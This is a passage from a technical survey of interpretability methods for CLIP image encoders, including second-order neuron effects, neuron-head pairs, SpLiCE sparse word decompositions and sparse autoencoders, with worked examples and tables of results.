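Gandelsman and colleagues instead calculate how much a neuron contributes to the final embedding through later attention heads, which they call the neuron's second-order effect. Let $p_i^{l,n}$ be the activation of neuron $n$ in layer $l$ on token $i$, and let $w^{l,n}$ be the neuron's fixed output vector.

1. The neuron adds $p_i^{l,n}w^{l,n}$ to token $i$ in the residual stream.
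2. Head $h$ in a later layer $l'$ gives token $i$ the attention weight $a_i^{l',h}$ and multiplies the token by its value-output matrix. The neuron's share of what reaches the class token is $a_i^{l',h}\,p_i^{l,n}\,W_{VO}^{l',h}w^{l,n}$.
3. The projection $P$ takes this vector into the space shared with text.
4. Summing over later layers, heads and tokens gives the second-order effect:

$$\phi_n^l=\sum_{l'>l}\;\sum_{h,\,i}\big[a_i^{l',h}\,p_i^{l,n}\big]\,\big[P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\big]$$

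The first bracket is a number that depends on the image, and the second is a vector fixed by the weights. Layer normalization rescales this vector for each image. Gandelsman and colleagues treat the normalization as they did for heads, and divide its offsets equally among the neurons.

Suppose a neuron has activation 2 on one patch and 0 elsewhere. Two later heads, A and B, transform the neuron's output vector, A into (1, 0) and B into (0, 1). In one image A attends to the patch with weight 0.3 and B with weight 0.1, and in another image the weights are swapped.

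| | Through head A | Through head B | Neuron's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A attends 0.3, B attends 0.1 | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.2) |
| A attends 0.1, B attends 0.3 | (0.2, 0) | (0, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.6) |

The neuron is equally active in both images, but its total effect points in different directions, with a cosine of 0.6 between them. Its effect through head A always points along (1, 0), and through head B along (0, 1). A neuron's total effect keeps the same direction across images only if its heads have similar directions or if their attention weights rise and fall together. Whether either condition holds in CLIP is an empirical question.

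### What the effects look like in ViT-B/32

Gandelsman and colleagues measured second-order effects in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 one layer at a time. They replaced the effects of all neurons in a layer with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet training images, then classified the validation images with the altered embeddings. Accuracy fell most when they altered layers 8, 9 and 10 of the twelve (counting from zero), which come just before the heads with the largest direct effects. In a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION data, the largest drop was smaller and more layers contributed.

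The paper concludes that each neuron has a significant effect on less than 2% of images. Accuracy hardly changed when each neuron's effect was kept only on the images where it was large and replaced with its average elsewhere. Accuracy fell considerably when the effect was replaced only on the 100 images where it was largest. If every neuron in a layer affected exactly 2% of images, an image would depend on average on about 61 of the layer's 3,072 neurons.

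To test for a single direction, they took the largest effects of each neuron and computed their first principal component $r_n^l$. They then replaced every effect in the layer with

$$\phi_n^l(I)\approx x_n^l(I)\,r_n^l+b_n^l$$

where $x_n^l(I)$ is a number for each image and $b_n^l$ is the neuron's average effect. Accuracy barely changed. They also compared second-order effects with indirect effects, which include every route through the later layers.

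| Effects of the neurons in layer 9 | Accuracy after averaging | Variance on the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |

Second-order effects are much closer to one-dimensional than indirect effects, which pass through later nonlinear layers and can change direction from image to image, but more than half of their variance still lies outside the first component. Discarding that variance could leave accuracy largely unchanged if it doesn't help separate ImageNet's classes, or if the errors of thousands of neurons partly cancel when summed. A label for the first component therefore describes the neuron's contribution to classification better than it describes the neuron's whole effect.

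The indirect figure is the model's accuracy when the neurons' activations stop varying with the image. The second-order figure is its accuracy when the neurons' contribution to the final sum is replaced with its average and every later layer keeps its original output. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the smaller indirect loss to self-repair and consider the second-order measure better at revealing what neurons do.

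Counterweights would suggest a different reading. If a neuron adds 5 to the "dog" score through attention heads and a later MLP always subtracts 2 in response, the neuron's net contribution is 3 even in the intact model. The second-order effect would be 5 because it omits the path through the MLP. Ahmad and colleagues worked with language models, so it is uncertain how much of the gap in CLIP has this cause.

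Some of the damage could come from the size of the change, regardless of what the neurons encode. Kousar and Zia controlled for size by shuffling the entries of each change an ablation makes, which keeps its length but destroys its content. In DeiT-Small, a standard vision transformer, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one. In the smallest MambaVision model, the two did almost the same damage. Running the same control on CLIP would show how much of the fall to 29.6% depends on what its neurons encode.

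### Labelling a neuron with text

Gandelsman and colleagues approximate each neuron's direction as a weighted sum of a few text embeddings:

$$r_n^l\approx\sum_j \gamma_j^{l,n}\,M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$$

Orthogonal matching pursuit chooses the texts and their weights, which can be negative. The candidates are the 10,000 or 30,000 most common English words, or about 28,000 sentences that ChatGPT wrote about ImageNet's classes. The experiments used 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 texts per neuron. With 128, accuracy on a tenth of ImageNet's validation images approached the original accuracy. Sentences did better than words when there were few texts per neuron, but the difference disappeared with more texts.

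As with TextSpan's 60 texts per head, this accuracy is weak support for the labels, because 128 well-chosen vectors can approximate almost any direction in ViT-B/32's 512-dimensional space. This experiment also doesn't compare the results with those from a pool of random vectors.

The lists and images for individual neurons are more informative. The table shows some of the leading texts for four neurons in layer 9, all with positive weights.

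| Neuron | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "Picture with falling snowflakes", "Photograph taken during a holiday service" | snowy, frost, closings, advent |
| 391 | "Image with a traditional wooden sled", "Image with a wooden cutting board" | woodworking, cedar, heirloom |
| 2137 | "Photo with a lime garnish", "Close-up photo of a melting popsicle" | refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan |
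| 2914 | "Photo that features a stretch limousine", "Image capturing a suit with pinstripes" | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet |

Neuron 2914 is polysemantic. Its words include names for a boat and several road vehicles, and the images with its largest second-order effects show both cars and boats. The words for neuron 4 are easier to connect, since snow can close schools and Advent falls in winter. "Cosmopolitan" makes sense for neuron 2137 as the name of a cocktail, although the word alone is ambiguous. The published lists give only the top four of each neuron's 128 texts. When Gandelsman and colleagues looked at the top 50 images per neuron instead of the top 10, they began to see concepts that these four texts don't cover.

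Negative weights make some lists harder to read. For neuron 974, "runners" and "races" have positive weights and "dolphin" has a negative one. But in the list of sentences, "Photograph taken during a race" is negative and a sentence about a hammerhead shark is positive. The lists agree if the signs in one are flipped. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so two runs of the software may have returned opposite versions. Comparing the direction with the neuron's largest effects would show which sign matches strong activations, which are positive because GELU's output never falls below about −0.17.

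Many older methods label a neuron by finding a common theme in the images that activate it most. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *MICLIP* that a large activation doesn't establish how a unit affects the output, and that even a negative activation can support a concept. Second-order labels avoid part of this problem because they describe what the neuron contributes to the embedding, but they depend on CLIP's shared space. Shi and colleagues instead train a linear map from a vision model's activations into CLIP's space, using both the input images and the model's predicted classes, so their method also applies to ordinary image classifiers.

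Gandelsman and colleagues also combine neurons' labels to describe an image. They select the neurons with unusually large effects on the image and add up the weights of the words in those neurons' lists, counting neurons with larger effects more. The resulting words fit the objects and places in their example images. The top word for each image came from the lists of only one or two neurons.

### Misleading images as a test of the labels

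If a neuron contributes to both "yacht" and "cabriolet", a picture with one of these might push CLIP towards the other. Gandelsman and colleagues used this idea to generate pictures that CLIP should misclassify. To make dogs that CLIP takes for deer, they start with the difference between the two text embeddings:

$$v=M_{\text{text}}(\text{deer})-M_{\text{text}}(\text{dog})$$

They select the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions have the largest dot products with $v$, ignoring the sign. Each word $j$ then gets the score

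$$w_j=\sum_n \gamma_j^{l,n}\,\langle v,r_n^l\rangle$$

Suppose "snow" has weight 0.4 in one neuron's list and 0.3 in another's, and the neurons' dot products with $v$ are 0.5 and −0.2 respectively. The score for "snow" is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.14. Reversing a neuron's direction changes the sign of both the weight and the dot product, so the arbitrary sign of a principal component doesn't affect the score.

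After removing near-synonyms of "deer", they gave the 25 highest-scoring words to the language model LLaMA3, which wrote picture descriptions that mentioned a dog but no deer. The image generator DeepFloyd IF then drew ten pictures for each of ten descriptions, and they manually removed pictures that contained a deer or lacked a dog. They ran the procedure three times for each task and compared it with three baselines: random neurons, labels computed from indirect effects, and words whose embeddings are most similar to $v$.

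The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that CLIP assigned to the wrong one of two classes.

| Picture → wrong class | Random neurons | Indirect effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → car | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Horse → car | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |

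Second-order labels produced the largest number of misleading pictures on every task. The result is clear for dogs and deer, but success rates on the other tasks are in single digits. For birds and frogs, second-order labels produced 3 more misleading pictures than similar words did, but this difference is uncertain because the standard deviations over the three runs were 4.5 for second-order labels and 2.9 for similar words.

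The experiment tests more than reconstruction accuracy, because the words had to predict how CLIP would classify new pictures. But it tests the labels of 100 neurons together, so many labels could be wrong as long as some useful words reached the top of the combined list. A low success rate also doesn't by itself show that the labels are bad, because the language model may leave out a word or the image generator may not draw it.

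The choice of neurons is also a weak point, because the dot product with $v$ doesn't account for how strongly a neuron activates on a particular image. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) criticizes similar scores for treating each unit inside CLIP as if it were the only one active. Its alternative score multiplies a unit's activation by the gradient of the image-text similarity, so it includes the activation's size and corrects for what the rest of the embedding already contains.

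### Neuron-head pairs in convolutional CLIP models

The worked example suggests using pairs of one neuron and one head as the unit of explanation. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* does this for CLIP models with a convolutional image encoder. These models apply a nonlinear function called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, after every residual addition, so the outputs of early layers don't add up to the embedding. The split therefore works only for the last step, where a single attention layer combines the image's positions into one vector.

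The "neurons" here are the output channels of the last convolutional block. If $z_i^n$ is the value of channel $n$ at position $i$, and $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is the row for that channel in head $h$'s value-output matrix, then

$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=\sum_{n}\sum_{h}\Big(\sum_i a_i^h(I)\,z_i^n(I)\Big)W_{VO}^{n,h}$$

apart from constant offsets. No layers come after this attention layer, so the contributions of the neurons add up to the whole embedding. In a vision transformer, by contrast, second-order effects are only some of the terms.

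The study approximated the contributions with their principal components and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

| Reconstruction | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron-head pair | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Three directions per neuron | 69.7% | 73.3% |

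The perfect result for pairs follows from the formula. A pair's contribution is always a number times the same row of the matrix, so one direction is enough. The loss for whole neurons is an empirical finding, and it means the heads' attention weights vary separately in these models. RN50x16 has 48 heads in its attention layer, so a neuron's direction can change far more than in the example with two heads.

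The model also relies on a minority of its roughly 147,000 neuron-head pairs. Keeping the same 20% of pairs for every image and replacing the contributions of the rest with their averages lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Keeping the top 10% of pairs gave nearly 38 points higher accuracy than keeping the same number of pairs by taking the top 10% of neurons with all their heads. A neuron's important contributions therefore pass through only some of the heads.

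Some neuron-head pairs represent a narrower concept than the neuron alone. Neuron 624 contributes most to pictures of butterflies, and its pair with head 21 contributes most to pictures of clothing with butterflies on it. But the pair's text label doesn't capture the clothing. Its leading words are "butterfly" and "grizzlies", with a negative weight for "roses", and the pair's direction is far more similar to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing". The study found the narrower concept by looking at images. It found further examples in all six neurons it examined. It had chosen these neurons from a group whose directions already matched an English word well, and used ChatGPT to suggest which heads to inspect.

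The study also reports that many more pairs than neurons have top images that look alike. But there are 48 times as many pairs as neurons, so the higher count doesn't show that a typical pair is less polysemantic than a typical neuron.

### Paths that these methods leave out

Both methods, like the split into patches, treat the attention weights as fixed. But a head computes these weights by comparing a query vector from the class token with a key vector from each token, and a neuron can change the query or the keys. A neuron that keeps later heads from attending to the background might therefore change the embedding a lot even if its second-order effect is small.

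Some neurons in CLIP strongly affect attention. Jiang and Dravid (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a small set that produces extremely large activations on a few tokens and distorts the attention maps. Moving these activations to an extra token made the maps cleaner and improved performance on several tasks. The convolutional model RN50x16 has a similar mechanism, where the class token attends very strongly to the last image token. The study of neuron-head pairs traced the strength of this attention to fewer than 18 neurons.

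Second-order effects also leave out paths from one neuron to another. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces similar paths in CLIP, but between learned features instead of neurons. For a picture of a mobile phone, an early feature responds to the phone's uniform blue colour, middle-layer features respond to the keypad and then to devices with buttons, and later features respond to communication devices.

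Part of such a path has the same simple form as a second-order effect. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) replaces MLP layers with transcoders, which are trained to imitate a layer using features that are rarely active. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later feature's input is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed dot product between its output vector and the later feature's input vector.

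Whether that 1 has any effect depends on the later feature's other inputs, because a feature or neuron can stay inactive despite a positive input. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that this makes their misleading pictures less effective, because a neuron that would push the embedding towards one concept may not activate when other neurons are already pushing it towards another.

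## Writing an image embedding as a short list of words

SpLiCE (Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings), which Bhalla and colleagues published in 2024, needs only the final image embedding, whereas the methods described so far use the image encoder's internals. It rewrites the embedding as a short list of words with nonnegative weights. The list for one close-up photograph includes "macro shot", and the list for a black-and-white one includes "blackandwhite bw".

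Multiplying each word's vector by its weight and adding the results gives a reconstruction of the embedding. If the list captures what the embedding contains, the reconstruction should be able to replace the original embedding.

### The procedure

1. Collect the most frequent words and two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned images. Drop near-duplicates and keep 10,000 words and 5,000 phrases.
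2. Embed each entry with CLIP's text encoder, subtract the average embedding of the vocabulary, and rescale the result to length one. These vectors form the columns of a matrix $C$.
3. Embed the image, subtract an average image embedding, and rescale to length one. The result is $z$.
4. Find the nonnegative weights $w$ that minimize an error plus a penalty:

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\;\lVert Cw-z\rVert^2+2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

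5. To recover an embedding, rescale $Cw$ to length one, add the average image embedding back, and rescale again.

The words come from web captions, so the vocabulary doesn't depend on any particular task. Bhalla and colleagues drop near-duplicates, which are entries whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another entry's. They also drop any two-word phrase whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average of its two words' embeddings, since the separate words already cover it. The two-word limit keeps entries readable but excludes names such as "American Staffordshire terrier".

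### Why images and words need separate centring

Without centring, the modality gap would make the fourth step fail. For MSCOCO photographs and captions, the average cosine is about 0.3 between two photographs or two captions, but close to zero between a photograph and a caption. Suppose all images lie near (1, 0) and all words near (0, 1). Any sum of words with nonnegative weights then points close to (0, 1), so it never comes close to an image. Subtracting the average image embedding from the images and the average text embedding from the text makes the average cosine zero in all three comparisons.

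Centring aligns the averages, but it doesn't guarantee that the embeddings of an image and the words that describe it point the same way. It could also remove useful information. To check this, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average image embedding, which they computed from MSCOCO, and got words such as "flickr", "posed" and "pics". These suggest that the average mostly represents being a photograph on the web. X-rays or satellite images would have a different average, so centring them with the MSCOCO average could add the same irrelevant words to every list.

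Later work has reused SpLiCE's centring step. Gentile and colleagues use it to label directions inside heads, and *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses a version that computes the text average from MSCOCO captions.

### Solving for the weights

The ideal description would use the fewest words that reach a chosen cosine similarity with the image, but finding it is infeasible. SpLiCE therefore penalizes the sum of the weights, $\lVert w\rVert_1$, instead of the number of words. Existing software can solve the resulting standard problem, called the Lasso, for all the weights at once, whereas matching pursuit picks one word at a time.

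Values of $\lambda$ around 0.2 to 0.3 give lists of 5 to 20 words for most datasets. Bhalla and colleagues chose this range partly because people in linguistic studies describe objects with up to about 20 properties.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "dog", "grass" and "ball", whose vectors $c_i$ have length one and are at right angles to one another. Each weight then has a simple formula, $w_i=\max(0,\,c_i\cdot z-\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.2$, an image at $z\approx(0.80, 0.59, 0.11)$ gets these weights:

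| Word | Dot product with the image | After subtracting 0.2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| grass | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| ball | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0 |

The list is "dog 0.60, grass 0.39", and its reconstruction has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the image embedding. "Ball" is missing even though the embedding contains some of it, and it would appear with a weight of 0.01 if $\lambda$ were 0.1. The penalty also distorts proportions, because subtracting the same amount from each word's weight shrinks the smaller weight by a larger fraction.

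### Why weights cannot be negative

Like COMP, SpLiCE excludes negative weights because they are hard to interpret. The word "tiger", for example, has no opposite. Some words do, so Bhalla and colleagues tested whether CLIP places antonyms in opposite directions, which would give them a cosine of −1. For 71 pairs of antonyms, the average cosine was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after. Adding "not" to a word changed its embedding even less, with average cosines of 0.87 before centring and 0.61 after.

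Subtracting "night" is therefore not the same as adding "day" in CLIP's space. The vocabulary contains both words of many such pairs, so either word can get its own positive weight.

### Overlapping words

Real word vectors overlap. Most of the experiments use the ViT-B/32 model, whose embeddings have 512 dimensions, so at most 512 of the 15,000 word vectors could be at right angles to one another. Because of this overlap, two similar images can get quite different lists.

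Let "dog" be (0.96, 0.28) and "puppy" be (0.96, −0.28). Their cosine is 0.84, so both would stay in the vocabulary. With $\lambda=0.2$, an image at (1, 0) gets a weight of 0.41 for each word. An image at (0.97, 0.24) gets 0.80 for "dog" and nothing for "puppy", even though its cosine is 0.97 with the first image and 0.86 with "puppy". A missing word is therefore weak evidence that the embedding lacks the concept.

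The actual vocabulary has many such overlaps. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) grouped a LAION vocabulary of 15,000 entries by embedding similarity and found 120 clusters. One cluster contains "kitchen", "kitchen design", "small kitchen" and "kitchen pantry", and another contains "staring", "gazing" and "observing". The solver returns one list, but a list with different words from the same clusters may fit almost as well.

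### When a short list can exist

Bhalla and colleagues give four conditions under which an image embedding is exactly a short sum of words. They describe an image by the amounts $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_k$ of the concepts it contains and by all its non-semantic properties, such as camera orientation and lighting.

1. Each image or text contains only a few concepts, so most of the $\omega_i$ are zero.
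2. The embedding depends on the concepts and on nothing non-semantic.
3. The embedding is linear in the amounts of the concepts.
4. An image and a text with the same concepts have the same embedding.

The second condition lets one ignore the non-semantic part. By the third, the embedding is a sum with one vector per concept, and by the fourth, these vectors are the same for images and texts:

$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\omega_i\,c_i$$

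The first condition makes the sum short. The proof in the paper's appendix also requires a fifth condition, that the vector $c_i$ is the embedding of the word for concept $i$. Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that the conditions hold exactly. The modality gap violates the fourth, which is why they centre the embeddings.

They tested linearity by joining two inputs. For images, they placed one picture in the top left quarter of a blank image and another in the bottom right quarter. For text, they appended one caption to another. They then looked for the weights $w_a$ and $w_b$ that bring $w_a z_a+w_b z_b$ closest to the embedding of the joined input, where $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the embeddings of the separate inputs.

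| Inputs | $w_a$ | $w_b$ | Cosine with the joint embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| MIT States images | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| MSCOCO captions | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

The joint embedding is roughly the average of the two parts. The similar weights mainly indicate that CLIP treats both positions alike, so the cosine is the more informative result. For three unrelated images with pairwise cosines of 0.3, it would be only about 0.37, so the narrow cone of image embeddings alone would not produce 0.76. But a cosine of 0.76 means that about 42% of the joint embedding's squared length lies outside any combination of the two parts, compared with about 23% for text.

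The test also covers only one kind of combination, two pictures side by side, so it doesn't show whether "red" and "cube" add up in the same way when they describe one object. A sum of words can't show which property belongs to which object. The words "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere" describe a red cube beside a blue sphere just as well as a blue cube beside a red sphere.

### How much accuracy survives

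On four datasets, Bhalla and colleagues replaced each image embedding with a reconstruction built from 20 to 35 words, then classified the images with the same method as before. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point on two of the datasets, but by nine on VOC 2007.

Three studies from 2026 measured larger losses. Peirone and colleagues tested OpenAI's ViT-B/32. *SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) tested ViT-L/14 on 500 ImageNet classes. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) ran the published code with its default settings on a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent. The ResNet-50 values are harmonic means of the accuracy on two groups of classes.

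| Study | Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhalla and colleagues | STL10 (common objects) | 96 | 96 |
| | SUN397 (scenes) | 67 | 66 |
| | Caltech101 (objects) | 90 | 86 |
| | VOC 2007 (objects) | 92 | 83 |
| Peirone and colleagues | ImageNet | 61.9 | 42.9 |
| Gordon and colleagues | ImageNet, 500 classes | 75 | 48 |
| Ozdemir and colleagues | ImageNet | 53.0 | 30.0 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 40.8 | 27.0 |
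| | Places365 (scenes) | 36.2 | 28.2 |
| | CUB (bird species) | 47.4 | 7.0 |

Part of the difference comes from the datasets. A few common words can separate a ship from a horse, but not one species of sparrow from another. The original paper also found that SpLiCE struggled on ImageNet, where many classes are animal breeds or species, and that adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy significantly.

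The loss on CIFAR-100 is harder to explain this way, because most of its classes are everyday things and the original paper reports accuracy close to CLIP's on the same dataset. A stronger penalty, which shortens the lists, could be the cause. SpLiCE therefore preserves CLIP's accuracy for some datasets and settings, but not in general.

With 512 nonzero weights, SpLiCE recovered all of CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100, MIT States and ImageNet. As with the long lists for heads and neurons, this accuracy is weak evidence that the words describe the images well, and 512 words are too many for a summary.

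The losses also affect image search. When Peirone and colleagues matched photographs from the Flickr30k collection to their captions, the top result was correct for 67.2% of photographs with the original embeddings and 36.4% with SpLiCE's reconstructions. SpLiCE is also slower, taking 339 milliseconds per image in Ozdemir and colleagues' measurements, compared with 5.8 for CLIP alone.

### Why the reconstruction is poor

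Bhalla and colleagues also compared their vocabulary with 15,000 random vectors. The words gave much higher zero-shot accuracy, but their reconstructions were often no closer to the original embeddings by cosine similarity. Gordon and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.58 and a relative squared error of 0.35 for SpLiCE. These figures probably refer to differently centred embeddings, because a reconstruction with a cosine similarity of 0.58 has a relative squared error of at least 0.66.

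According to the original paper, CLIP violates the second condition because its embeddings contain non-semantic "noise" as well as meaning, and the words capture only the meaning. This would explain why accuracy is good but cosine similarity is poor. A result from video supports part of this explanation. Peirone and colleagues applied SpLiCE to a newer vision-language model and compared the word weights within 610 pairs of videos. The similarity of the weights had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings of how alike the videos were. Comparing the model's original embedding of one video with the other video's caption gave a correlation of 0.52. The words therefore seem to retain much of what people notice in a video.

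Alternatively, the words may miss meaningful content. The results for birds support this explanation, because a bird's species is neither noise nor lighting, and it could be identified far more often from CLIP's embedding than from the words. The improvement from adding ImageNet's class names supports it too. The line between semantic and non-semantic content is also unclear, since SpLiCE's lists include words for camera distance and black-and-white photography.

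Zhao and coauthors tried to prove that a fixed vocabulary must lose information. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the columns of $C^*$ are the model's true concepts and $Z^*$ holds their weights in a set of images $A$. If every combination of the words in $C_W$ misses the true concepts by at least $\delta$, then

$$\min_Z\lVert A-ZC_W^{\top}\rVert_F\;\ge\;\sigma_k(Z^*)\,\delta$$

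where $\sigma_k(Z^*)$ is the smallest singular value of the weights. The theorem allows any number of words and negative weights. Under those rules, 15,000 word vectors almost certainly span all 512 dimensions, so $\delta$ is zero and the bound guarantees no error at all. In practice, the loss comes from requiring the list to be short and the weights to be nonnegative.

Peirone and colleagues suggest a further cause: image and text embeddings have different geometries even after centring. Two images can be close together while the words that describe them are far apart.

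These explanations are compatible, and the accuracy results don't show how much each contributes. A more direct test would be to train a classifier on the part of the embedding that the words leave out, $z-Cw$. If the classifier could identify bird species or count objects, this remainder would contain meaning that the list had missed. If it could predict only things like camera orientation, the original explanation would be right.

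### Which design choices matter

Bhalla and colleagues tested the design by changing one choice at a time. They measured zero-shot accuracy and cosine similarity on CIFAR-100, and semantic relevance on MSCOCO. To measure relevance, they embedded the words on SpLiCE's list and the words in human captions, then calculated the distance between the two sets.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| No centring | Worse on all three measures |
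| Negative weights allowed | Slightly better cosine, lower relevance |
| Concepts written by a language model for classification | Much worse accuracy and cosine |
| Words from MSCOCO captions instead of LAION | Almost no difference in accuracy or cosine |
| 5,000 words instead of 10,000 | Lower accuracy, same cosine |

The case for centring is clear, but the relevance result for negative weights is weaker evidence because captions rarely mention what is absent from a picture. A list that correctly gave "night" a negative weight for a daytime scene would still score badly. People in a small user study preferred SpLiCE's explanations to those of two other methods, but the study measured only their impressions of the explanations.

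Halving the vocabulary lowered accuracy without changing the cosine, so a vocabulary can lose useful words while the reconstruction appears equally good.

### Finding "swimwear" in CIFAR-100

SpLiCE summarizes a whole dataset by decomposing every image and combining the weights. Auditing a dataset for a suspected bias this way needs no labels for that bias, and it can work even if the reconstructions are poor, as long as the words help a person find the right images.

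Bhalla and colleagues compared the classes "woman" and "man" in CIFAR-100, a widely used image dataset. For "woman", the ten most common concepts included "swimwear" and "bra". For "man", the only clothing-related concepts among the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". This difference reflected a bias in the dataset. When they looked through the 600 images in the "woman" class, they found that at least 70 showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partially undressed.

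SpLiCE can also show how a collection of images changes over time. In a collection of cars from 1991 to 2012, the weights for "yellow" and "convertible" generally rose and fell with the actual shares of yellow cars and convertibles. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) applies the same decomposition to text embeddings, to compare class descriptions before and after a training method adjusts their wording. Users can also edit the weights, for example by setting the weight for "glasses" to zero for photographs of faces.

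Some words in these lists reflect CLIP's associations rather than what the images show. "Doll" was the seventh most common concept for ImageNet's "kimono" class, although every picture showed a real person. "Lilac flowers" was prominent for monarch butterflies, but nearly half of those validation images did contain purple flowers. The two lists look equally plausible, so an auditor has to check the images to tell whether a word describes them.

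A word's absence from a list is harder to interpret, because the lists consist mostly of nouns, which Bhalla and colleagues think may also cover other properties. For example, "lemon" covers both "yellow" and "fruit", so an auditor who searched only for "yellow" could miss a dataset full of lemons.

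## Choosing between a fixed vocabulary and a learned dictionary

SpLiCE's vocabulary is fixed in advance, so its lists can miss concepts that CLIP represents. The alternative is to learn directions from the embeddings first, then look for words to describe them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each embedding as a weighted sum of learned directions, which form its dictionary.

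### Learning directions and then naming them

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained SAEs on CLIP embeddings of the images in CC3M, a public collection of about three million captioned pictures. They didn't use the captions. For an embedding $a$, the encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder adds up the features' directions:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E^{\top}a),\qquad \hat a=W_D^{\top}f=\sum_c f_c\,p_c$$

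Here $f_c$ is the activation of feature $c$, and $p_c$ is its direction. There are many more features than dimensions in the embedding. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activations:

$$\lVert \hat a-a\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

SpLiCE and an SAE minimize almost the same quantity. SpLiCE uses fixed word embeddings as its directions and has to solve for the weights of each new image, while an SAE learns its directions during training and then needs only one pass through the encoder per image.

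Each feature's name is the word whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to its direction:

$$\mathrm{name}(c)=\arg\max_{v}\,\cos\big(p_c,\,M_{\text{text}}(v)\big)$$

The candidates $v$ are the 20,000 most frequent English words.

Suppose "sand" is (1, 0), "sea" is (0, 1), and the training set has many beach images with embeddings at (0.8, 0.6). A word list could represent a beach as 0.8 "sand" plus 0.6 "sea". An SAE could learn (0.8, 0.6) as a single feature, which lowers the sum of the weights from 1.4 to 1. But if the vocabulary lacks "beach", the feature's name will be "sand", the closest word.

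Rao and colleagues found two features that were both named "bridge". When they added more specific phrases to the vocabulary, the names became "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge". When they removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with famous bridges of these kinds. The features stayed the same, so a user can correct a bad name without retraining. In SpLiCE, by contrast, a missing word changes the decomposition itself.

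In a user study, participants viewed the images that most activated each feature and judged whether those images shared a concept and whether the feature's name fit. The SAE's features were more consistent than CLIP's own neurons. Features were less consistent when the cosine between their direction and the embedding of their name was lower, so a low cosine can warn that a feature is inconsistent.

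Another test compared the features with the labelled attributes of a set of scene photographs. The features' overlap with the labels was 18.3 out of 100, while searching CLIP with each attribute's name scored 22.0. A user who already knows which attribute to look for may therefore not need a learned dictionary.

Rao and colleagues also trained classifiers on the feature activations alone. With a ViT-B/16, accuracy on ImageNet was 79.5%, compared with 80.2% for a classifier trained on the original embeddings. On the scene dataset Places365, both reached 55.1%, so the features keep most of the information in the embedding. These accuracies don't measure how well the names fit the features, because shuffling the names would leave them unchanged.

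### Reconstruction, sparsity and missing names

The penalty in the loss makes all activations too small, just as it shrinks SpLiCE's weights. A common replacement, TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest activations, but then a plain photograph of a cup gets as many features as a crowded street. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls. During training it reconstructs each embedding $x$ several times, keeping more features each time, and adds up the errors:

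$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{i}\alpha_i\,\lVert x-\hat x_i\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat x_i$ uses only the $k_i$ largest activations, with $k_i$ ranging from 64 to all 6,144 features. The weights $\alpha_i$ are either all equal or larger for smaller $k_i$. The table compares SAEs trained on ViT-L/14 embeddings. The number of active features is calculated from the published share of zeros.

| SAE | Active features per image | Variance left unexplained | Features with a validated name |
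|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, weak penalty | about 2,750 | 0.2% | 8 |
| ReLU, stronger penalty | about 2,160 | 0.4% | 29 |
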